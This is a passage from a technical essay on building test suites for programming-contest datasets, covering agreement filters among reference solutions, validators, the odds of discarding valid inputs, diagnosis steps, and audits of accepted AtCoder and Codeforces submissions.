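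The process stops after three rounds of revision, or earlier if the true positive rate reaches 95% and the true negative rate reaches 90%. These targets can protect a test that exposes a real bug, but the test is more likely to be lost when more accepted solutions share that bug. Suppose a problem has 309 accepted solutions, six of which overflow on a valid test. The true positive rate is then 98%, so if the tests also reject enough incorrect solutions, the process stops and the test is kept. If 20 solutions overflow, the rate is only 93.5%, so the process continues and the model receives the 20 failures as evidence against the test.

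If incorrect solutions in the pool contain the same overflow, removing the test may let them pass, and the next report will list them as missed. This pushes the model back toward inputs that trigger the overflow, but it would need one that fails the solutions labelled incorrect and not those labelled correct, which is impossible if the programs behave alike.

| Stage | True positive rate | True negative rate |
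|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| After one revision | 89.20% | 89.62% |
| After two | 89.35% | 90.30% |
| After three | 89.37% | 90.89% |

Cai and colleagues present these gains as an improvement in the tests. Much of the rise in the true positive rate may well come from better tests, but the rate would also rise if the model removed tests that had caught real bugs in accepted solutions. The researchers don't separate the two effects. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* also objects that the process repairs the test, although the disagreement could be evidence that the accepted solution is wrong.

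The high initial error rate supports Cai and colleagues. Their first tests rejected about 14% of accepted solutions, whereas the studies of AtCoder found bugs in 3% or less. The two sets of problems differ, but most of the 14% probably came from bad tests or faulty output comparison. The revised tests were also useful for training, as a small model trained on them solved 34.57% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 29.61% for the best result with CodeContests+.

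### Test generators that delete failing tests

Tools that write unit tests for ordinary software often have only one implementation, the code under test, and use it as their reference. With a single reference, disagreement can't occur, and any wrong output can become the expected output.

In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) gave human-written code with known bugs to tools such as CoverUp and CoverAgent, which keep generated tests that pass and drop those that fail. A test reveals a bug only by failing, so this design removes the tests that reveal bugs. It can also keep tests that require the buggy behaviour, and those tests will fail when a programmer corrects the code.

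Other tools also require passing tests. Meta's TestGen-LLM, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes it, accepts a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, the amount of code that the tests run. CoverUp needs a fully passing suite to measure coverage, according to *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026). Researchers often evaluate such tools by coverage too. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that most evaluations rely on the assumption that the code under test is correct. Under that assumption, a deleted test can never count as a missed bug.

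*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) generated tests for merged changes in real projects and tracked the projects' later development. It concludes that unchecked tests may record faulty behaviour as correct, and the bugs can then persist through later versions. The developers' own tests largely failed to catch these bugs.

### The case for discarding them anyway

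Most failing tests are bad tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* reports that only about half of the unit tests a language model generated passed when no filtering was applied, and that invalid tests were a major reason. A tool that kept every failing test would hide the few that reveal bugs among many that don't.

Asking a language model whether the input is invalid or the references are wrong does not yet solve the problem. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a model wrote expected results from a plain-language specification. The tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs known to trigger them. A model's answers based on the problem statement therefore can't reliably override the references, and using them that way would add the model's own wrong expected outputs to the tests.

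A builder who has only the references' outputs has even less information. The valid list [2000000000, 2000000000] and the invalid list [3, 1, 2] can produce identical outputs, so no rule based only on outputs can keep the first and discard the second.

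## Weighing wrongly kept against wrongly discarded inputs

A dataset builder who can't tell from the outputs whether a flagged input is valid still has to keep it or discard it. The chance that a flagged input is invalid depends on how common invalid inputs are, just as the chance that a positive medical test indicates disease depends on how common the disease is.

### How many discarded inputs are valid

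Three numbers describe the filter's behaviour:

- **p** is the share of generated inputs that are invalid.
- **s** is the chance that the filter flags an invalid input. (In the earlier calculation for CodeContests, s was the share of invalid inputs that passed.)
- **f** is the chance that it flags a valid input.

A generated input is both invalid and flagged with probability sp, and both valid and flagged with probability f(1 − p). The share of flagged inputs that are valid is therefore

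$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{f(1-p)}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

In the same way, the share of kept inputs that are invalid is

$$P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{kept})=\frac{(1-s)p}{(1-s)p+(1-f)(1-p)}.$$

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 inputs from each of two generators, with s = 0.5 and f = 0.02. All the values are illustrative, not measured.

| | Poor generator, p = 0.30 | Better generator, p = 0.03 |
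|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs discarded | 1,500 | 150 |
| Valid inputs discarded | 140 | 194 |
| **Share of discarded inputs that are valid** | **8.5%** | **56.4%** |
| Invalid inputs kept | 1,500 | 150 |
| Valid inputs kept | 6,860 | 9,506 |
| **Share of kept inputs that are invalid** | **17.9%** | **1.6%** |

With the better generator, the filter discards only slightly more valid inputs but removes a tenth as many invalid ones. As generators improve, valid inputs therefore make up a larger share of what the same rule discards. They make up more than half once p falls below f/(s + f), which is 3.8% here.

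The change may be larger in practice, because s and f probably don't stay fixed. A better generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, such as supplying too few integers, so its remaining invalid inputs may break constraints that few references depend on. It may also produce more inputs at the edges of the input domain, where references are more likely to fail. If s fell to 0.25 and f rose to 0.04, 84% of the inputs discarded at p = 0.03 would be valid.

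Both values of p are realistic. Zhang and colleagues' validators rejected about 30% of their new tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, the invalid share of the AtCoder tests ranged from 0.08% to 3.79% across five coding agents and was 1.67% for a random generator. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.02, valid inputs would make up 50% of those discarded at the agents' highest rate, 70% at the random generator's rate and 98% at the agents' lowest rate.

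Running a validator first, as Yang and colleagues did, also lowers p for the agreement filter that follows. Suppose a validator removes 95% of the poor generator's invalid inputs and no valid ones. Then only 2.1% of the remaining inputs are invalid, and about 65% of the inputs the agreement filter discards are valid.

The closest real figure counts programs rather than inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* confirmed that 906 accepted submissions failed on at least one valid input and dropped another 1,094 that failed only on invalid ones, so 45% of these 2,000 submissions had a real bug. Invalid inputs made up less than 4% of each agent's tests but accounted for more than half of these failures, which suggests s is much larger than f. However, one invalid test can make hundreds of submissions to the same problem fail, so the share among flagged inputs could be very different.

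### The effect of more references

Under the unanimity rule, adding references raises both s and f. How far f rises depends on whether the references fail on the same valid inputs. Suppose each reference fails on 1% of valid inputs. The failures could be independent or all fall on the same 2% of valid inputs, with each reference failing on half of those, as in the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model. The table shows f in both cases, assuming that all failing references print the same wrong output.

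| References | f if failures are independent | f if failures fall on the same 2% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 2.0% |

If failures are independent, the discarded inputs are no harder than the rest, so a new program is equally likely to fail on the remaining inputs. The builder can generate more inputs to replace those discarded.

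If failures are concentrated, the 2% of inputs that the filter discards are the hard ones, so the smaller loss is the more serious one. Real failures are at least partly concentrated. Of the 125 findings that *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* withdrew, 123 came from the one problem where its eight references were the outliers.

Allowing one of the 30 references to fail reduces f from 26% to 3.6% if failures are independent. It makes almost no difference if failures are concentrated on hard inputs, because about 15 references fail on each one. Allowing one failure also makes the filter miss more invalid inputs. If an invalid input affects one solution in ten, the filter would flag it 82% of the time, compared with 96% under strict unanimity.

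### When to discard a flagged input

Let $C_{\text{keep}}$ be the cost of keeping an invalid input and $C_{\text{lose}}$ the cost of losing a valid one. The builder should discard a flagged input when

$$P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{flagged})\,C_{\text{keep}} > P(\text{valid}\mid\text{flagged})\,C_{\text{lose}}.$$

This is the same as requiring

$$\frac{C_{\text{lose}}}{C_{\text{keep}}}<\frac{sp}{f(1-p)}.$$

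The right-hand side is 10.7 for the poor generator and 0.77 for the better one. With the poor generator, the builder should discard flagged inputs unless losing a valid input is almost 11 times as harmful as keeping an invalid one. With the better generator, discarding them makes sense only if keeping an invalid input is at least 1.3 times as harmful as losing a valid one.

Keeping invalid inputs and discarding valid ones are both likely to do more harm for flagged inputs than for typical ones. If the references disagree on an invalid input, at least one correct program will fail the resulting test, whichever output the builder stores. A flagged valid input has often exposed a fault in an accepted program, so it may catch the same fault in later submissions.

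Keeping a valid input helps only if the stored output is right. *X-Coder* (2026) measured how often a majority vote among eight model-written solutions gave the wrong output, using 20 tests from each of 500 tasks in the TACO-verified dataset. The vote was wrong on 5.27% of the tests. The rate is probably higher on inputs where the solutions disagree, and the builder should consider this risk when deciding whether to keep a flagged input.

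### Rewards for training

Under an all-or-nothing reward, an invalid test can do harm every time the problem comes up in training, whereas losing a valid test matters only if no remaining test catches the same faults. Keeping an invalid input is therefore probably more harmful than discarding a valid one, and the builder should usually discard flagged inputs. The decision is easy when the generator is poor, but with a good generator it depends on how much harm each mistake does, which is hard to estimate.

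Zhou and colleagues, who also generate tests for training, pay particular attention to the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. This is consistent with the cost rule, because their validator first removes invalid inputs, and when few of those remain, losing valid inputs becomes the larger concern.

Strict filtering can also bias which problems are kept. Chambon and colleagues warn that a pipeline may remove every problem on which the new tests reject many solutions labelled correct. The remaining problems may mostly be easier ones whose original tests were already adequate, and a model would learn little from them.

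The hard valid inputs that *CodeHacker* added to CodeContests+ also helped on problems with a single correct output, raising the true negative rate from 85.72% to 96.31% while the true positive rate fell only from 96.02% to 95.86%. A small model trained with these inputs also did better on LiveCodeBench at every difficulty level. However, a reference solution had to pass every new input, so the results don't directly measure the value of inputs on which references fail.

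### Public benchmarks

Both errors are harmful in a public benchmark because people rank models by small differences in score. When *CodeHacker* retested five models or model settings with harder inputs, their scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5-Mini had scored 78.4%, just behind Gemini-3.0-Flash at 78.6%, but it moved ahead on the harder inputs, with 76.7% against 76.5%. Gaps this small could be noise, but they are enough to change the order in a published table.

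A benchmark is usually small enough for people to inspect the flagged inputs, so the builder doesn't have to choose between keeping and discarding them automatically. If inspection always gives the right answer and costs c per input, it is the cheapest option when

$$c<\min\{P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{flagged})\,C_{\text{keep}},\;P(\text{valid}\mid\text{flagged})\,C_{\text{lose}}\}.$$

If either mistake counts as a loss of one unit, inspecting a flagged input is worth up to 0.085 units with the poor generator and up to 0.44 with the better one. The better generator also leaves fewer inputs to inspect, 344 of every 10,000 instead of 1,640.

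Some inspection of this kind is practical. *CodeHacker* reports that its researchers reviewed every validator and checker their system had changed, and that expert programmers inspected a random sample of 600 generated inputs and found them all valid.

### Searches for bugs in the references

Someone looking for bugs in the reference solutions should keep every flagged input until they have checked whether it is valid. The valid ones are the inputs they are looking for, and an invalid one only takes time to rule out. In the illustrations, a person would inspect about 12 flagged inputs for each valid one with the poor generator, and fewer than two with the better generator.

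Inspection can still take a lot of work. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes generated tests meant to catch bugs in new code changes. Engineers examined 600 "weak catches", test failures that might or might not reveal a bug, and a second engineer checked each assessment. They studied the code change, the test and its execution record to find patterns in the false alarms, so that rules could be used to identify similar cases later. When a failure looked like a real bug, they asked the change's author and reviewers about it.

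### When a replacement input is good enough

Losing a valid input does little harm if the generator can quickly produce another that catches the same faults. If the filter wrongly discards 2% of valid inputs (f = 0.02), a builder needs to generate only about 1,020 valid inputs to keep 1,000.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* shows that the number of inputs is a poor guide to their value. In an experiment on 41 Codeforces problems, the researchers ran several simpler generators for longer, aiming for 60 valid inputs per problem. One of them, which mutated sample inputs as CodeContests does, initially produced a median of 14 on the problems with records. The extra runs raised its average to 54.1 per problem, more than the coding agent's 43.8. But 50 of its inputs caught only 50.5% of the faulty programs in the comparison, while the agent's inputs caught 95.2%.

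More inputs from the same generator may also keep testing the same things. In that experiment, 20 inputs from a simple random generator caught 37.7% of the faulty programs, 40 caught 43.7%, and 60 caught 46.0%.

Replacement works worst for rare corner cases, such as the one-element list [5], on which every reference crashed. If the generator picks n uniformly between 1 and 200,000, a replacement has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of having n = 1. A generator that always sets n to 1 won't help either, because the same references will crash on every list it produces.

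If 30% of accepted programs fail on a corner case, a random pool of eight references has only a 6% chance of containing none of those programs. Otherwise, at least one reference fails whenever the generator produces that case, and the unanimity rule will nearly always discard the input. The builder then needs different references rather than more inputs.

### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

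Researchers have measured p for several generators, although the results depend on the validators used. Released datasets such as CodeContests don't give p directly if their builders filtered them before release.

The evidence on s is indirect. The earlier estimate that the 30 solutions in CodeContests caught between 51% and 95% of the invalid inputs depends on the share of inputs that were valid before filtering, which is unknown. A filter with two or three reference solutions would probably catch fewer invalid inputs.

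A search of recent papers found no direct estimate of f. Chambon and colleagues report pass rates for correct solutions before and after adding tests, but these can't be used to estimate f because they combine failures caused by invalid inputs with failures caused by real bugs, and they count programs rather than inputs.

The Codeforces experiment in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* gives a rough upper limit on f. The agent produced an average of 49.5 inputs per problem, and 43.8 passed both a validator and a comparison of three accepted solutions. The comparison required at least two solutions to finish and all finished outputs to match. The checks removed about 12% of the inputs, some of which may have been invalid, so f was at most about 12% under this rule. The 2% used in the illustrations is below this limit, but the true value could be several times higher or lower.

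We also don't know how much harm a wrongly kept or wrongly discarded input does. Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without a validator, but this measured only the combined effect of many invalid tests. No similar experiment has compared training with and without the valid inputs that an agreement filter discards.

The accepted programs and random valid inputs that Liu and colleagues used to build *TrickyBugs* should allow a direct estimate of f. Drawing random groups of these programs and counting how often they disagree or crash would give f for any number of references. This estimate would apply only to random inputs, so measuring how often the filter discards valid corner cases would require a separate set of them.

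## How to find out why an input was flagged

A builder can often find out why the references failed on an input by running a few inexpensive tests. The filter has to save enough information for this. For each reference solution, the record should contain the output, the exit code, the time and memory used, and the place where any crash occurred. The builder can then work through these steps and stop when the cause is clear:

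1. Run a validator on the input. If it rejects the input, confirm that the problem statement really contains the broken constraint.
2. Run each reference solution two or three more times on an idle machine, and look for failures that disappear or outputs that change.
3. If the problem allows several correct outputs, judge each output with a checker.
4. If the input is small enough, solve it by brute force, which means trying every possibility. This gives the correct output without relying on the references.
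5. If brute force is too slow, run a larger pool of accepted solutions and see how their outputs divide.

The builder then makes one of four decisions:

- **Keep** the input if it is valid and the references' output is right.
- **Correct** the stored output, the comparison or the resource limits if the input is valid but one of these is wrong.
- **Quarantine** the input if the cause is still unclear. This means leaving it out of the test suite but saving it with its record.
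- **Discard** the input if it is invalid.

The validator has to run before the larger pool of programs, because an invalid input has no right or wrong output, even if many programs print the same one. It should also run on inputs that the filter did not flag. For example, the unsorted list [3, 1, 2] with t = 4 causes no crash or disagreement, so only a validator can catch it.

### Diagnosing the running example

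The table applies these steps to inputs from earlier sections, using the versions of programs A, B and C that caused each failure.

| Input | What the references did | What settles the cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, followed by four integers | All crashed | Validator: an integer is missing | Discard |
| [3, 1, 2], t = 3 | A printed NO, B and C printed YES | Validator: the list is out of order | Discard |
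| A list containing 3,000,000,000 | A crashed, B and C agreed | Validator: the element exceeds the limit | Discard |
| 200,000 valid integers | B ran out of memory, A and C agreed | Rerun: B gives the same output with more memory | Keep, after checking the official memory limit |
| [1, 2, 3, 4], t = 5, where the program prints positions | A and C printed 1 and 4, B printed 2 and 3 | Checker: both pairs sum to 5 | Keep, and correct the comparison |
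| [2000000000, 2000000000], t = 4,000,000,000 | A and C printed NO, B printed YES | Brute force: the only pair sums to t | Correct the majority's output to YES |
| [5], t = 10 | All crashed | Brute force: there is no pair | Keep, with NO as the output |

The unanimity rule would have discarded all seven inputs, although four of them are valid.

A brute-force program for this problem needs only two nested loops that add every pair. It should use integers that can't overflow, because an input with few elements can still contain large numbers. On [5] the inner loop never runs, so the program prints NO without reading a second element.

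A YES is easier to confirm than a NO. Two positions whose elements sum to t prove that the answer is YES, even in a list of 200,000 integers. A brute-force program has to check the sums of all 20 billion pairs to prove a NO. That would exceed a contest's time limit, but a builder can let the program run longer.

When an input is too large for brute force, the builder can try to shrink it. If A and B disagree on a long list, the builder removes some of its elements, updates n, and runs the validator and both programs again. If A and B still disagree, the shorter list replaces the longer one. This may reduce a list that causes an overflow to two elements. Shrinking doesn't help with faults that depend on size, such as a stack overflow that occurs only on the longest lists.

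Many real bugs appear on tiny inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* describes an accepted AtCoder program that looks for repeated pieces of text. On the string "aa", which is short enough to check by hand, it printed 0 instead of 1 because it never counted a one-letter repeat that involved the first letter.

When brute force shows that a reference is wrong, the builder should also recheck the outputs it helped choose, since A and C can agree on a wrong output without raising a flag. The builder should repair or replace the faulty references, then run the new ones on every stored input with large sums.

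### Building a validator

The first step is only as reliable as the validator. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model reads the problem statement, lists the constraints on ranges, format and structure, and writes a program to check them. The program reports which constraint an input breaks and, where possible, on which line. This helps diagnosis because a person can compare the report with the problem statement.

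Wang and colleagues divide the model's mistakes into two kinds. The model may understand a constraint but write faulty code to check it, or it may overlook the constraint altogether. In the first case, if the validator rejects a sample input, the model receives that sample and revises its program. The researchers can't detect overlooked constraints with the samples or by any other automatic method.

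The validating function in *HARDTESTGEN* returns only true or false, and the system runs reference solutions only on inputs that the function accepts. This saves computing time, but when the function rejects a valid input by mistake, there is no stated reason and no reference output to examine. A builder who uses such a function should inspect a sample of the rejected inputs.

The system also shows the validator to the model that writes the generators, which the researchers found makes valid inputs more likely. But the generators may then have the same omissions as the validator. If the validator doesn't check that the list is sorted, the model may not write a generator that sorts it.

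The reference solutions provide a second check. *HARDTESTGEN* runs up to eight human solutions and looks for two whose outputs match on more than 90% of the inputs. Two solutions can meet this threshold and still disagree on a few inputs. If they match on 95 out of 100, for example, there are five left to diagnose.

### Attacking the validator

*CodeHacker* tests validators more actively by having a language model attack them in two ways. In a bypass attack, the model tries to write an invalid input that the validator accepts. In a rejection attack, it tries to write a valid but unusual input that the validator rejects. For the running problem, the invalid list [3, 1, 2] would expose a validator that ignores the order, and the valid list [3, 3] would expose one that requires each element to exceed the one before.

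If either attack succeeds, the model receives the misjudged input and writes a new validator. The process ends when both attacks fail for a set number of consecutive rounds.

These attacks can find faults that sample inputs miss. One of the faulty validators described earlier accepted far more than the permitted 100,000 friendships. No valid sample could have revealed this, but a bypass attack with 100,001 friendships would. The other rejected 0 where the statement allowed it, and 0 is one of the values *CodeHacker* suggests for rejection attacks.

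The method still depends on the model interpreting the statement correctly, because the model labels which attack inputs are valid. If it misses the sorting constraint, it may label [3, 1, 2] as valid and then "repair" a validator that correctly rejected it. The researchers reduced this risk by reviewing every validator the process changed.

*CodeHacker* uses similar attacks on checkers. The model writes a wrong output that looks right, or a correct output that differs from the usual one. The model may misjudge the correct output, so the system uses only small inputs, asks for step-by-step reasoning and has a separate model review the result. The paper describes these extra safeguards for checkers, not validators.

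### Constraints that are hard to check

Human experts had to write or repair a validator or checker for *CodeHacker* in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems with a Codeforces rating above 2,000.

A problem statement may guarantee that a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route along the edges that visits every node exactly once. Nobody knows a fast way to decide whether an arbitrary graph has one. A validator can try all 3.6 million orders of ten nodes, but it can't try every order of 100,000. Even an expert can't write a validator that is certain to finish in reasonable time on every graph of that size.

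The generator can avoid this difficulty by choosing the path before it builds the graph. It puts the nodes in random order, connects each one to the next, and then adds other edges. If it saves the order in a separate file, a validator can quickly confirm that each node is connected to the next. This works only for inputs whose generator saved the path, so other inputs may have to stay in quarantine.

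A validator also can't resolve an ambiguous problem statement, because it only applies its author's reading of which inputs are allowed.

### An audit of accepted programs

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* applied most of these steps to 106 AtCoder problems. The researchers used five coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their own work. For each problem, an agent received the statement and one accepted solution and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It did not see the official tests or the programs the researchers planned to examine.

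The researchers ran the inputs on the 20,375 accepted C++ submissions and took the majority output of the eight references as correct. One of the eight was the solution the agents had seen, but it could not form a majority alone. They suspected a submission if it crashed or printed a different output.

This differs slightly from the reference filter because the suspected programs were not the references. But if one of them had been a reference, the unanimity rule would have flagged the same input, so the researchers had to distinguish between the same possible causes.

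A language model wrote each validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge. Before using a validator, the researchers required it to accept every official input and reject an empty one. If a validator failed either check, they treated the validity of that problem's inputs as unknown. They ran each suspected program three times on the input and dropped any whose failure was unstable or did not recur.

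The table shows what happened to 746 submissions that failed the tests written by OpenAI's Codex but had no wrong answer or crash on the official tests.

| Diagnosis | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Bug confirmed | 589 |
| A larger pool of accepted solutions supported the submission | 125 |
| Outputs differed only through rounding | 15 |
| The official tests did catch the submission, through a timeout | 10 |
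| The failure was unstable or did not recur | 7 |

About one suspected bug in five therefore had another explanation. The 589 confirmed cases cover 74 of the 106 problems. In 545 cases the program printed a wrong answer, and in the other 44 it crashed.

AtCoder's tests performed about as well as the five agents' tests on submissions that AtCoder had originally rejected. Counting only wrong answers and crashes, AtCoder's tests caught 93.6% of the wrong programs in the comparison, the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%.

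### How much the validators mattered

The researchers then applied the same checks to all five agents' findings. Of the 906 submissions with confirmed bugs, Codex alone exposed 130, and the other agents exposed 317 that Codex did not.

The researchers dropped 1,094 submissions for failing only on invalid inputs. None of these were among Codex's confirmed findings, so someone who tested the procedure only with Codex might have thought the validator unnecessary. For the other agents, the validator removed more suspected bugs than it kept.

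The researchers did not ask the agents for valid replacements for the dropped inputs. Some of the 1,094 programs may therefore contain bugs that a valid input would expose, and the researchers describe 906 as a minimum.

A model from a different family wrote invalid inputs to test the validators, without seeing their code. On 25 problems, it damaged the format of official inputs in 354 ways, such as by cutting them short or adding extra values. On 18 problems, it wrote 62 inputs in the right format that broke a deeper constraint, such as a tree containing a cycle. The validators rejected all of them.

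This is encouraging, but 62 inputs are not many. If they were a random sample, finding no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. Inputs for the same problem also test the same validator, so the 62 inputs provide less evidence than 62 independent cases would.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* notes that a validator can create a false bug report only by accepting invalid inputs, while rejecting valid ones makes the bug count too low. For a dataset builder, rejecting valid inputs is the more serious mistake, because the procedure is meant to save them. Requiring the validator to accept all official inputs helps, but most contest sites keep those inputs private, and the official inputs may not include every unusual valid case.

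### Checking the confirmed bugs again

To recheck Codex's 589 findings, a language model wrote new solvers without seeing the code of the programs that had printed wrong answers. The researchers report no remaining disagreement between these solvers and the references. For the 44 crashes, a model examined the code to find the cause of each.

An author of the paper then checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and upheld them all. Of these, 202 were a random sample drawn within each problem, from which the researchers calculate that the share of false findings is probably no higher than 1.87%. The other was the only finding that the new solvers had not confirmed, because its solver produced no usable output.

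Three references would have preserved all 589 findings, but a single reference would have preserved only 92.5%. This comparison starts from findings that had already passed the later checks, so it doesn't show how many false findings a smaller pool would have let in at the start.

### When a larger pool disagrees

To check the eight references, the researchers ran up to 80 accepted submissions on each disputed input. If most agreed with the suspected program, the researchers withdrew the finding. Of the 125 withdrawn findings, 123 came from the problem described earlier, where the full sample of 200 accepted submissions gave the same result.

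The suspected programs appear to have been part of this sample. If so, those 123 programs could outvote the other 77 by themselves, and the second vote adds little evidence beyond their disagreement with the references. Either the references were wrong or more than half of the accepted programs shared a bug. Brute force on a small input could have shown which, but the paper reports only the vote for this problem.

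Withdrawing the findings was still sensible, because the researchers wanted to report only bugs they could defend. A dataset builder in the same position should quarantine the inputs.

A larger pool of solutions can be worse than a small one. In 15 Codeforces cases, the researchers sided with three human solutions over a larger panel of model-written ones.

These 15 cases provide little evidence about inputs on which the human solutions disagree. The researchers skipped inputs without an agreed human output, so the panel never voted on them, even though they most need a diagnosis.

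### Where the audit's method does not apply

The researchers excluded problems with several correct outputs, including seven of the original 48 in the Codeforces experiment, so their results don't show how well the procedure works when it depends on a checker. The method also needs accepted solutions, which a newly written problem may not have.

The researchers did not count timeouts as bugs, partly because timeouts depend on the processor. They also had no way to tell whether the problem setters meant to allow an algorithm that is slow on every machine. If a reference times out on a valid input, a builder can still use the output from faster references, but should set the input aside as a speed test until the intended time limit is clear.

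The submissions were the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer. They made up 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, and the researchers do not claim that the same error rate applies to AtCoder as a whole.

### Unexpected verdicts on Codeforces

Codeforces reports such conflicts during contests. Contestants can "hack" one another's programs by submitting an input they expect to make the program fail. The site's validators can reject invalid hacks, but a valid one may also make a solution that the problem's authors trust fail. The site then displays "Unexpected verdict". This account relies on posts by users who have encountered the message, not on official documentation.

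A Codeforces user, Leasier, received this message after trying to hack another contestant's program and asked what it meant. One reply suggested that the hack had probably defeated the reference solution as well. Another explained that some solution marked as correct in Polygon, where authors prepare Codeforces problems, had failed the test. That solution need not be the authors' main one.

Leasier later reported that the message had changed to "Successful hacking attempt (tl)", where "tl" stands for time limit. So the site eventually counted the input as a successful hack, even though it had first conflicted with a trusted solution. The unanimity rule would have deleted it. Nobody in the thread explains who or what changed the verdict, and Leasier received the same message on two more hacks.

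The person who submits an input can't always tell why it was flagged. In *"Unexpected Verdict" in hacks of Grakn Forces*, feecIe6418 (2020) described trying to hack their own program in a Codeforces contest. The first hack succeeded, but the same program passed in 982 milliseconds when they submitted it again. They generated a harder input to make sure the program would fail, and the site returned "Unexpected verdict". A friend who tried to hack the program got the same message. feecIe6418 asked whether the system or the authors' solution was at fault.

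A dataset builder can copy this approach by quarantining any input that the validator accepts but a reference solution fails on. The record should name the failing reference and include its output or error, so that a reviewer can start with the program most likely to be wrong.
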